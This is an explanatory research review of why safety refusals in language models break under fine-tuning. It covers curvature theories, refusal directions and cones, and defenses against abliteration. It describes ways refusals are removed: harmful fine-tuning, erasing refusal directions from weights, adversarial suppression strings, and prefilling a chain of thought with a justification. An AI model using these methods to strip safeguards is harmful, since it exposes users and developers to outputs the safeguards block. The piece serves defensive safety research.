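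Two papers from 2026 try to explain why safety behavior often doesn't survive fine-tuning. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues argue that training can start out harmless and then curve toward the weight changes that damage refusals most. Guo and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model still recognizes harm, but that fine-tuning has disrupted the path from recognizing it to refusing.

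### How small the overlap should be

A model with seven billion weights is a point in a space of seven billion dimensions, and a fine-tuning update is an arrow from one point to another. Suppose refusals depend on only 100 perpendicular directions in that space. If the arrow has length one, the squares of its seven billion components add up to one. If it also points in a random direction, each square averages one seven-billionth. The expected share of the squared length that falls in the 100 directions is therefore

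```
100 / 7,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000000014
```

or about 1.4 in 100 million. Springer and colleagues prove this for any number of directions and weights, and show that a much larger overlap is very unlikely.

Small random changes to a chat model's weights leave its refusals intact. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) introduced the term "safety basin" for the region around a model in which this holds. As *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes the finding, small random changes inside the basin preserve safety, while fine-tuning on harmful data moves the model out of it. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) concluded with 99% confidence that, at one fixed size of change, more than 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged.

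Chen and colleagues then scaled real fine-tuning updates to the same lengths as the random ones. An update from Qwen's own further training of the model behaved much like a random change. With an update from Alpaca, the safe region was narrower. With an update from ten training steps on harmful data, refusals collapsed quickly while the model's other abilities held up. Because the lengths matched, these differences must come from the updates' directions. They also searched for the worst possible direction, and a tiny step along it ruined every ability they tested.

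*Navigating the Safety Landscape* found a basin only for safety, and a different shape for knowledge of mathematics, history and policy, but Chen and colleagues found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge too. If they are right, having a basin can't explain why refusals fail before other abilities do.

### Fisher information

Both explanations rely on curvature, which measures how strongly a small weight change in a given direction alters a model's output probabilities. The standard measure is the Fisher information. To compute it, researchers give the model a prompt, sample an answer from the model's own probabilities, and calculate the gradient *g*, which shows how the log probability of that answer changes with each weight. They multiply *g* as a column by *g* as a row and average the results over many prompts and answers:

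```
F = average of g × gᵀ
KL(original ‖ changed) ≈ ½ × Δᵀ F Δ
```

Here Δ is the change in the weights. The KL divergence between the two models is zero when Δ is zero and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero, and for small changes its curvature determines how fast it rises.

Suppose a model has two weights, with a curvature of 100 along the first and 0.01 along the second. Changing the first weight by 0.1 produces a divergence of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. The same change to the second produces 0.00005, or 10,000 times less. In a real model the sensitive directions combine many weights, but the matrix *F* still gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature. Researchers say *F* has low rank when a few of these directions account for nearly all the curvature.

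The harm an update does depends on curvature as well as on its overlap with the sensitive directions. An update that lies almost entirely outside those directions can still do harm if the curvature along them is high enough.

### How training can curve toward refusals

Springer and colleagues distinguish two ways in which fine-tuning can damage refusals. In one, training on examples that directly conflict with refusals moves the weights along sensitive directions from the first step. The distance moved grows in proportion to training time, so the loss of safety grows with the square of training time.

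The harder case is a task that seems unrelated, such as school mathematics. For this case they define an "alignment instability condition", which has three parts:

- *Low-rank sensitivity.* A few directions hold nearly all the curvature for refusals, and each has a curvature of at least λ.
- *Initial orthogonality.* The gradient of the fine-tuning task starts out nearly perpendicular to those directions.
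- *Curvature coupling.* As training moves the weights, the gradient turns toward the sensitive directions, with a strength of at least γ.

A model with two weights shows how coupling works. Let *x* be a weight that doesn't affect refusals and *y* one that does, both starting at zero, and let the loss on the fine-tuning task be *x* + 0.2*xy*. At first, changing *y* doesn't affect this loss, so training only lowers *x*. Once *x* is negative, raising *y* also lowers the loss, so training raises *y* too. After time *t*, *x* is about −*t* and *y* is about 0.1*t*². Training has therefore changed the weight that controls refusals, even though the task doesn't involve them.

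The general argument has the same form. Springer and colleagues treat training as a smooth path and expand it around the starting point:

```
change in weights ≈ −t × g + ½ × t² × H g
```

In this formula *g* is the gradient of the task loss at the start, and *H* describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The term in *t* contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions, because *g* is nearly perpendicular to them. The term in *t*² does contribute, and coupling guarantees that its part there has a size of at least ½γ*t*². The loss of safety depends on the square of that drift:

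```
loss ≈ ½ × λ × (½ × γ × t²)² = λγ²t⁴ / 8
```

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the early loss by 16. If λ is 10 in the two-weight model, the loss is about 0.05 at *t* = 1 and 0.8 at *t* = 2. Springer and colleagues think this is why refusals seem to collapse suddenly even though the underlying change is smooth.

### What the fourth-power law assumes

The main text assumes that the original model gives exactly the answers its developers want on safety questions. An appendix replaces this with a weaker condition on how the loss behaves near the starting point. The argument also treats training as continuous gradient descent, whereas real training takes separate steps on small batches, usually with an optimizer that rescales each step. It covers only an early period of unspecified length. At the very beginning, even a slight overlap between the task gradient and the sensitive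 directions can outweigh the drift.

The published proof also has a gap. It approximates the loss with a quadratic formula whose error can be as large as a constant times *t*³. For small *t* this is larger than *t*⁴ (at *t* = 0.1, 0.001 against 0.0001), so the error could cancel the loss that the proof should guarantee. The law may still be true, but it needs a further condition to keep the error small.

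Springer and colleagues call the damage "structurally inevitable", but that holds at most for a model and task that meet all three parts of the condition. They did not measure the coupling in any model, because they considered the calculation to require too much compute.

Other work provides only weak evidence on whether harmless training starts out perpendicular to the sensitive directions. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the gradients for a user's task and for safety pointed partly against each other in a large fraction of training steps. Two random directions do that half the time, so the size of the conflict would be more informative than its sign. Asif and Amiri found that interference between the training updates and a model's refusal directions rose sharply during fine-tuning. Coupling would produce such a rise, but they trained on harmful examples, which probably conflict with refusals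 from the start.

### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues checked for low-rank sensitivity by calculating gradients on 100 safe answers, separately for each weight matrix. They found that a few directions held most of the curvature. This is partly a result of the method, since a matrix built from 100 gradients can't have a rank above 100. The steep decline in curvature within those 100 directions is more informative, but without a similar measurement for some other ability, it doesn't show that refusals are unusual.

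They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. For each, they computed an overlap score, an estimate of how much of the final weight change lies along high-curvature directions. A judge model rated the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Adapter, Qwen3-1.7B | Adapter, Llama-3.2-3B | All weights, Qwen3-1.7B | All weights, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
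| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.68 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| School mathematics, 100 random examples | 3.63 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Alpaca, 100 riskiest examples | 3.15 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.55 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.51 |

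When the researchers trained all the weights, the overlap score separated the bad advice and the openly harmful answers from the harmless data, but it did not clearly pick out the riskiest Alpaca examples, which raised the Llama model's harmfulness to 3.70. With low-rank adapters, the score did not clearly track harmfulness, which is a serious weakness in a theory of why small adapters remove refusals. Springer and colleagues suspect that adapters introduce new dominant directions, which would make the original model's curvature a poor predictor of their effects.

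They also write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the adapters left the Llama model with a harmfulness score of 1.10, slightly below its starting score. The condition may not hold for those two adapters' tasks.

Even the successes provide little evidence about drift, because the score is calculated from the finished update. A high value could mean that training moved along sensitive directions from the beginning or that it curved into them later. To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure the overlap repeatedly during training. The fourth-power law would need the same kind of test.

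### Recognizing harm and acting on it

Guo and colleagues instead assume that safety training teaches a model to connect what it already knows about harm to refusal. Several studies of how models handle sensitive requests support this view.

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes four models that gave very different answers to politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of cases, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately in 88%. Yet simple classifiers could use any of the four models' activations to distinguish sensitive questions from ordinary ones with 94% to 99% accuracy. Knowing that a model has detected a sensitive question therefore isn't enough to predict its answer. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) draws the same conclusion from nine models and adds that the connection between detection and behavior varies by developer.

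The link between recognizing harm and refusing also seems to form later in training than the moral knowledge itself. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* traced both through the training of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The directions that represent moral content had settled by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees. The chat model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model, so most of it was built after pretraining. Removing the refusal direction barely changed the model's moral judgments. Arditi and colleagues found more continuity between base and chat models, since their base models already separated harmful from harmless requests along the chat models' refusal directions.

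Safety training may also make this connection through very small changes to the model. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) used artificial data that combined tasks with safe or unsafe subjects. They found that safety training changed MLP weights only minimally, and that these changes caused the model to process unsafe inputs separately from safe ones.

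### Curvature before and after fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues measured the curvature for refusals in a Llama-3.1-8B model and compared it with the curvature for answering science questions, a comparison that Springer and colleagues lacked. They looked at the 64 directions with the highest curvature in each weight matrix. On average, the top direction held 0.491 of the total for refusals and 0.271 for science. The gap was wider in the second-to-last layer, at 0.718 against 0.223.

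The difference is modest by another measure. Guo and colleagues found that 8 directions held more than an average share of the curvature for refusals, compared with 11 for science answers. Refusals are also much more alike than answers to science questions. If most refusals open with the same few words, their gradients will be similar and the top direction will hold more of the total curvature, whatever the subject. A fairer comparison would use harmless answers that are equally repetitive.

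Concentrated curvature also doesn't guarantee that a small adapter can move the weights along the high-curvature directions. A single direction in weight space specifies a change to every entry of a matrix, and that matrix of changes may have high rank. There is some reason to expect a low rank, because the gradient from each token is a column times a row, which has rank one. If a few stock opening words produce most of the curvature, the top direction should be close to a sum of a few such products. Neither group tested this.

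Guo and colleagues then tracked the curvature during training. After about 10,000 extra safety examples, the highest curvature for refusals had fallen roughly a hundredfold in most layers. After 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, it fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the final layer, in the matrix that writes the MLP's output back into the activations. In the matching test with science questions, the final layer's curvature rose only 1.2-fold. They conclude that harmless fine-tuning makes the last part of the refusal path sharp again, so further small changes can easily disrupt it, while the path to science answers stays mostly unchanged.

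Their own behavioral results make the role of curvature less certain. By the quadratic formula, a hundredfold fall in curvature should reduce the damage from the same update a hundredfold. But the model with the extra safety training lost most of its refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, much as the released model did. Either the updates were too large for the formula to apply, or the measured curvature was not what made the refusals fragile.

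### Reading and swapping activations

Guo and colleagues found the surviving refusal signal in their fine-tuned model by applying the model's final output step at each layer, just before the first word of the answer. They also calculated a margin, the highest score among words that begin a refusal minus the highest score among words that begin a compliant answer. After fine-tuning, this margin never became positive.

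This reading is only a correlation, so the researchers also used activation patching. They ran the same harmful request through the safe model and the fine-tuned one, copied the safe model's activations at one layer into the fine-tuned model, and let the run finish. They measured a patch's effect as the share of the gap between the two models' margins that it closed. If the fine-tuned model's margin is −2, the safe model's is 3, and the patched model's is 1, the patch closes three of five units, or 60%.

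Patching had more effect at later layers, and at the final layer it restored 96.9% of the safe model's margin. The reverse patch, from the fine-tuned model into the safe one, turned the margin negative.

The 96.9% figure is weak evidence of where fine-tuning did the damage. Only the output step follows the final layer, so copying the activations there transfers nearly the whole result. If the two models have similar output steps, the figure would be close to 100% wherever the damage was. The effects at earlier layers are more informative, but they could be weaker because the patch covered only one word position, and later layers could still use the fine-tuned model's activations for the rest of the prompt.

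Other evidence places part of the path much earlier. In each of three intact models, Frank found a middle-layer attention head that helps trigger refusal and later heads that strengthen the signal. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the trigger head weakened five of the six later heads he tested. Any single head had little influence. Phi-4-mini still refused all 30 test requests with its trigger head disabled, and 18 of 30 after an intervention on 26 heads.

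In the medical version of Llama 2 that Chhabra and colleagues studied, the refusal signal from earlier layers was already weaker. The last layer may therefore be where the failure becomes visible in Guo and colleagues' model, but not the only place where fine-tuning can break the path.

### What quick recovery shows

Models that stop refusing after fine-tuning can relearn to refuse from a few safety examples. This suggests that fine-tuning did not destroy their knowledge of harm, since restoring that knowledge should take a lot of data. Ten safety examples were enough to repair Guo and colleagues' models after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. *Safety at One Shot*, by Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), reports recovery from a single example. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 100 harmful examples had raised its rate of compliance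 with harmful requests from 1.5% to 95.5%, and one safety example brought it to 0%.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the gradient from safety examples lies mostly in a few directions, which are almost exactly opposite to the gradients from harmful examples, so a small step undoes much of the damage. The finding also fits the view that a low-rank update can switch refusals off, since a similar update can switch them back on.

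A model that learns from one example to refuse hundreds of different harmful requests, and still does its ordinary tasks, must be able to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones, so its knowledge of harm has almost certainly survived fine-tuning. But this knowledge may come entirely from pretraining, so quick recovery doesn't show that anything added by safety training remains. In Mistral-7B, the single example reduced harmful compliance to 16.4%, below the original model's 23.6%, so the model also learned something new beyond recovering its earlier behavior. A useful control would be to give the same few examples to a model that had never had safety training. If it learned to refuse as quickly, recovery would mostly show that refusals are easy to teach.

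Guo and colleagues also recovered refusals without changing any weights, by starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". After fine-tuning, this cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with about 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the safety-related representations are intact. But Qi and colleagues got a similar effect from base models with no safety training, so the fine-tuned models may only be finishing the sentence the way it usually ends.

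*Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (2024) reports that fine-tuned models keep safety-related activations similar to those of the original models. Directions taken from the original model reduced harmful answers from 60% to below 1% in models fine-tuned on toxic data. But Asif and Amiri found that the refusal directions had moved after harmful fine-tuning. These findings may both be right, because a direction can shift and still be close enough to work.

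### Whether safety training makes refusals sharp or flat

The two explanations conflict over the model's state before fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues assume that refusals already depend on a few directions of sharp curvature. Guo and colleagues found that safety training flattens those directions and that harmless fine-tuning sharpens some of them again.

Part of the conflict is about wording, since curvature can be concentrated in a few directions and still be low in all of them. Springer and colleagues' theory sets no minimum for λ, so it also allows for a flatter model, which would suffer proportionally less damage from the same drift. The results on random changes don't resolve the rest of the conflict, because Guo and colleagues measured the single sharpest direction in each matrix rather than an average one.

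The measurement may be flawed because both groups used the empirical Fisher, which replaces answers sampled from the model with answers from a dataset. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) showed that the empirical Fisher can shrink toward zero because a model fits the dataset's answers well, even when the real curvature does not. A 2025 tutorial, *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, also warns that the two are different.

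A model with one weight shows how large the difference between the true and empirical Fisher information can be. If the weight is the gap between the model's scores for refusing and complying, and *p* is the probability that it refuses, the true Fisher information is *p*(1 − *p*). When the dataset's answers are all refusals, the empirical Fisher information is (1 − *p*)².

| Probability of refusing | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
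|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 96.7% | 0.032 | 0.0011 |

Safety training that raised *p* from 90% to 99% would reduce the true curvature ninefold and the empirical estimate a hundredfold. If fine-tuning then lowered *p* to 96.7%, the estimate would rise 11-fold and the true curvature about threefold. These numbers are illustrative, but Guo and colleagues' setup is prone to this problem. They measured curvature on 100 examples from the set used for the extra safety training, so the model had learned those refusals directly. Much of the flattening could reflect how well it had learned them, and some of the later sharpening could result from lost refusals rather than cause them.

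A worse fit to the refusals can't be the full explanation, because by itself it would tend to increase the gradients throughout the model, whereas the middle layers kept getting flatter while the final layer sharpened.

A third curvature study is inconclusive. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) mapped how a Llama 3 model's loss changes as its weights move. Fine-tuning changed the pattern of curvature by 1.46% on harmful content and 20.37% on general data. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves safety behavior largely in place. But their measure is based on correlation, so it would be zero even if the curvature had risen 11-fold everywhere. The harmful test set also contains only requests, without answers, so the loss seems to reflect how well the model predicts the text of a harmful request rather than whether it refuses.

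Researchers could get a better measurement by estimating the true Fisher information instead of the empirical version. Kunstner and colleagues point out that this takes no more computation, because it only requires replacing each recorded answer with one sampled from the model. Researchers could make the estimate on harmful requests that the model never trained on, for the base model, the chat model and a series of checkpoints from the first steps of harmless fine-tuning. They may also be able to measure the coupling that Springer and colleagues left unmeasured, because the product *H g* is approximately the gradient after a tiny step along *g* minus the gradient at the original weights, divided by the size of the step.

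If Springer and colleagues are right, the chat model's true curvature will be high in a few directions, and the update's overlap with those directions will start near zero and grow with the square of training time. If Guo and colleagues are right, safety training will lower the true curvature, and the final layer will sharpen before harmful compliance rises. If the layer sharpened only after refusals had begun to fail, the sharpening would be an effect of the damage rather than its cause.

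## Whether refusal uses several directions, and whether training can spread it out

If refusals use more directions than the one Arditi and colleagues found in each model, they might be harder to remove with a small update. If refusals are concentrated because of how developers train models to refuse, different training might spread them out.

### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of subtracting averages. They wanted adding more of a direction to make refusal steadily more likely, and erasing it to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

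They then looked for whole regions in which every direction has these properties. The regions they found are cones. A cone contains every direction that can be made by adding a few perpendicular directions together, using only weights that are zero or positive:

```
r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ      every λ ≥ 0, and at least one λ > 0
```

If the perpendicular directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), whereas the subspace they span contains both. The weights can't be negative because adding the reverse of a refusal direction makes a model refuse less.

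Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They checked each cone by drawing 256 random directions from it and erasing them one at a time. In cones with more dimensions, more of these directions had little effect, especially in the smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions leveled off at four.

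The optimized directions also affected other behavior less. Erasing the difference-of-means direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while erasing an optimized one lowered it to 56.7. Across seven models, the drop was 40% smaller on average with optimized directions. Some of the damage to truthfulness in the earlier experiments therefore came from the choice of direction, not from the loss of refusals.

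### Perpendicular directions can share one mechanism

Five perpendicular directions may all affect refusal through a single mechanism. Suppose refusals depend only on the direction (0.71, 0.71). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the refusal direction, so adding either one strengthens the refusal signal. Erasing (1, 0) from the activation (5, 5) leaves (0, 5), which halves the signal. If refusals fail once the signal falls below some threshold, erasing either direction could be enough. If five perpendicular directions shared the signal equally, erasing one would remove only a fifth of it, which would also fit the weaker results in larger cones.

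When Wollschläger and colleagues erased one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the activations in later layers also became less aligned with the other. They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that erasing either direction leave the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this standard, and each new one had less effect than the last but still much more than a random direction.

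The best evidence that these directions involve different mechanisms is that their effects add up. In Gemma 2 2B, harmful compliance kept rising as the researchers erased more independent directions together. They had to erase four to get more compliance than they got by erasing the difference-of-means direction alone, so this model seems to have one strong refusal direction and several weaker ones. Erasing several difference-of-means directions from different layers gave no such increase.

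It is less clear how much the model normally uses the weaker directions. The researchers found strings of text that suppressed one of them, and prompts with these strings produced harmful answers 36% of the time. But the search for the strings also rewarded compliance directly, so the suppression may not have caused the harmful answers. The researchers also optimized all their directions toward the same target answers, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

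### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as when someone asks a chatbot what it had for breakfast or leaves out information it needs. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 sets of refused requests in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six sets concern safety, content rules or professional advice. Two contain requests that assume abilities or a body the model lacks, two contain requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer, and one contains harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. Each set gives its own difference-of-means direction.

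In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.01, so 0.5 looks like a large overlap.

However, the method creates some of that overlap. Ten of the 11 directions come from subtracting the same average activation on harmless requests. If that average and the averages for two refusal sets were all equally far apart, the two directions would be sides of an equilateral triangle. They would meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even if the two kinds of refusal had nothing in common. The similarities alone are therefore poor evidence of a shared mechanism.

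#### Adding the directions

The paper's more informative experiments changed the activations, and it argues from them that the 11 directions act as a single control. Adding any one of them strongly enough made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of the requests it should refuse and 93% to 100% of those it should answer, up from 50% of each in the test set. Only the style of refusal differed. Adding the direction from requests that treated the model as human made it emphasize that it wasn't, and adding the one from incomplete requests made it give short, confused replies.

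A model that refuses almost everything shows little about how the directions differ. The paper also reports a similar trade-off at lower strengths, which is better evidence. However, the non-safety directions took effect somewhat more gradually, and the direction from incomplete requests reached only a 50% refusal rate in Qwen.

#### Erasing the directions

Erasing the safety direction, by contrast, stopped the models from refusing most safety-related requests, but they still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety sets. If every refusal depended on this direction, those refusals should have disappeared too. Both results can be right, because a direction can be enough to cause a refusal without being necessary for every refusal.

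The different kinds of refusal still have a lot in common. In a test that covered all 11 sets, a direction built from a mixture of them reversed 70% to 87% of refusals, while the main safety direction reversed only 2% to 14%. The low figure for the safety direction is hard to reconcile with the reported collapse of safety refusals, or with the near-total effect that Arditi and colleagues got from one direction in Llama-3-8B. Noise may explain part of the disagreement, because the test used directions estimated from only 32 refused requests each.

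The paper then used sparse autoencoders, networks that express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Some features appeared in many kinds of refusal, but more appeared in only one or a few. This is consistent with a shared mechanism that has additions for particular subjects and styles.

The count of 11 overstates the evidence that refusing harmful requests uses many directions. The directions for safety and content rules were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or abilities, and much of what remained after the erasure was unrelated to harm.

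### A model that one direction did not unlock

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, is the clearest exception to the view that refusal uses a single direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, published in September 2026, reports that erasing a refusal direction measured at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of held-out refusals into coherent answers. Erasing a direction measured at the end of the model's chain of thought reversed none. Erasing a third direction, averaged over the chain of thought, stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the model incoherent.

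The same paper found large differences among other models. Erasing one direction lowered the refusal rate from 57.5% to 0% in Olmo 3 7B and from 100% to 0% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. The edit also lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60.4%, while random changes of the same size left it at about 74.7%. Refusal and moral judgment therefore seem to share a representation in this model.

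The paper concludes that gpt-oss spreads refusal over several directions. That is plausible, but the failure of three particular directions does not prove it, because a null result can depend on the technique used. In Olmo, for example, erasing the same direction in another way did not remove refusals overall. It changed the model's decision on 50 of 100 harmful requests, and 33 of those changes were toward refusing.

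Many parts of a model can also contribute to a refusal that still depends on one direction. Attention heads supply much of Olmo's refusal signal, and by the paper's measure it takes 67 heads to account for 80% of the heads' combined contribution. Erasing one direction still removed the model's refusals, because different heads can write to the same direction.

Although gpt-oss resisted the edit, its refusals could still be bypassed. When the researchers began its chain of thought with an argument that the request was acceptable, it complied with 6 of 10 harmful requests that it had otherwise refused every time. When they repeated the test, it complied with 5 of the 10.

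### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Some of the directions may belong to successive steps in a single process. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) separates a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out the refusal. Two successive steps do not make refusals more robust, because interrupting either one stops them. Extra directions protect a model only if they work in parallel, so that one can still produce a refusal when another fails.

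The harmfulness and refusal signals can look separate or nearly identical, depending on where researchers measure them. The cosine similarity of 0.16 in gpt-oss compares harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction with refusal at a later point. When *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* measured both at the end of the instruction, the similarity was 0.977, largely because overlapping sets of requests defined the two directions. During the chain of thought, it was 0.49. The 0.16 figure therefore doesn't mean that refusal is unrelated to harmfulness.

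An experiment on Olmo provides better evidence of what refusals depend on. Researchers swapped activations within 42 pairs of closely matched requests that called for opposite judgments. Swapping only the part of the activations in 16 directions related to morality reproduced 66% of the effect of a full swap on moral judgment, but only 24% of its effect on refusal. Swapping a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Olmo's refusals thus seem to depend on a narrow signal of harm, and not on most of what the model represents about right and wrong.

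In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the swap reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on moral judgment. This may explain why erasing one direction worked well in Olmo and poorly in Llama. But gpt-oss does not fit this pattern, because its refusals also seem to follow a narrow harm signal, yet erasing one direction barely affected them. The four models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether the explanation is correct.

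### Several directions are still few

A rank-8 adapter can erase up to eight directions from each matrix it modifies, so it matters little whether refusal uses one direction or five. Even if the 11 kinds of refusal used perpendicular directions, a rank-16 adapter could erase them all, and in fact they overlap. None of these studies found nearly enough independent directions to make rank a serious obstacle.

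An adapter may be able to stop refusals without erasing the refusal directions. In the Llama model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless examples, the refusal signal remained, but a stronger compliance signal overrode it. The number of refusal directions therefore doesn't set a minimum rank for an update that stops refusals.

More directions could still help against accidental damage. Suppose three directions could each produce refusals alone, and fine-tuning on harmless data disabled each in 30% of cases. If the failures were independent, all three would fail in 2.7% of cases. In practice they probably wouldn't be independent, since the same training examples would affect all three. But a model with backup directions should be safer than one without them, which gives developers a reason to try to create them.

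### Training longer refusals

Most refusals are short and nearly identical, which may be why refusal ends up so concentrated. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* by training models to give longer refusals. Each new refusal began with a neutral overview of the topic, then declined the request and explained the ethical reason. The researchers fine-tuned three chat models on 4,289 of these examples mixed with 5,711 ordinary ones. They then edited the refusal direction out of each model's weights, a technique commonly called abliteration.

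| Model | Refusals, original | Original after edit | Refusals, longer version | Longer version after edit | MMLU, original | MMLU, longer version | MMLU, longer version after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% | 92.7% | 47.5 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 65.6 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% | 96.7% | 60.9 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

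The edit lowered refusal rates by 78 to 80 percentage points in the original models, but by at most 9.1 points in the retrained ones.

Before any edit, the retraining lowered MMLU scores by about a point and made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The edit then did more general damage to the retrained models than to the originals. About 11% of the retrained Llama model's answers became incoherent, while the edited original remained fully coherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusals had become more entangled with the model's other abilities. Some of the remaining refusals may be incoherent answers, because the judge only assessed whether an answer was safe.

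The results don't establish that the length of the refusals was responsible. The original models had not received extra training on the 4,289 harmful requests, so further safety training of any kind might have helped. A fairer comparison would train the original models on the same requests with short refusals. The activations are mixed evidence that refusals had spread out. In the Qwen models, the edit reduced the distance between average activations on harmful and harmless requests by 34% to 38% in the originals and 10% to 13% in the retrained versions. In Llama, the reductions were much closer, at 26% and 18%.

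### Training refusals to survive the loss of a direction

Other methods train for redundancy directly. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* trains the model in rounds. Each round finds a direction that the model's refusals currently depend on, blocks it along with those from earlier rounds, and trains the model to refuse without them. The aim is for refusal to use several directions in parallel, none of which is essential.

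*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which blocks the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions during training. The paper reports that the model's refusals also survived tests with perpendicular and independent directions like those of Wollschläger and colleagues, which is a stronger result than surviving the loss of the single direction used in training.

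But a model can resist an edit without spreading refusal across more directions. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites an experiment in which adversarial safety training moved a 7-billion-parameter model's refusal representation to an earlier layer, where it still had few dimensions. Young also compared older and newer open models and found that removing refusals has not become uniformly harder.

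### Hiding the direction

Some defenses leave refusal concentrated in one direction and try to make that direction harder to find. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) modify a small number of MLP neurons so that harmful requests shift activations strongly along decoy directions perpendicular to the refusal direction. Subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones then yields mostly the decoy, and erasing it leaves most of the refusal signal in place.

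In Llama-3-8B, this reduced harmful compliance after a standard edit from 85.1% to 1.8%, and the rate stayed below 10% in all six model families. The Llama model's MMLU score fell slightly, from 68.1 to 66.8, as did its score for conversation quality, from 7.89 to 7.38 out of 10.

The decoys worked less well against attackers who adapted to them. In the worst case, harmful compliance reached 65%, though it also reached 58% with the best defense that required retraining. An automated editing tool got 18% harmful compliance from the model with decoys, compared with 88.7% from the original model and 1.3% from the best retrained one. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that retraining distributes refusal over many weights, while their decoy edits are easier to locate.

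Using more decoys makes each one weaker if their total strength is fixed. With a total strength of *B*, each of *k* equally strong decoys can have a strength of at most *B*/√*k*, so four decoys can each be at most half as strong as a single one. In the experiments, more varied decoys protected better against removing 16 directions but worse against removing one.

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) disguises the refusal signal instead. The method rewrites some matrices to produce random substitutes, or aliases, for refusal-related activations, and adjusts later matrices to process them correctly. In Llama-3-8B, a standard edit lowered the refusal score from 10.03 to 5.69 without the aliases and from 10.24 to 7.85 with them. In Gemma-2-9B, the aliases raised the score after the edit from −16.0 to −1.3, still far below the original model's 7.1. They also lowered Gemma's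 score on school mathematics from 56.2% to 33.6%.

### Making harmful and harmless requests harder to separate

The newest of these defenses tries to remove the difference that the edit relies on. In *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained a rank-32 adapter to make harmful and harmless requests overlap along the difference-of-means direction, while also training the model to keep its original refusals and its ordinary answers. They measured the separation as

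```
separability = (gap between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)
```

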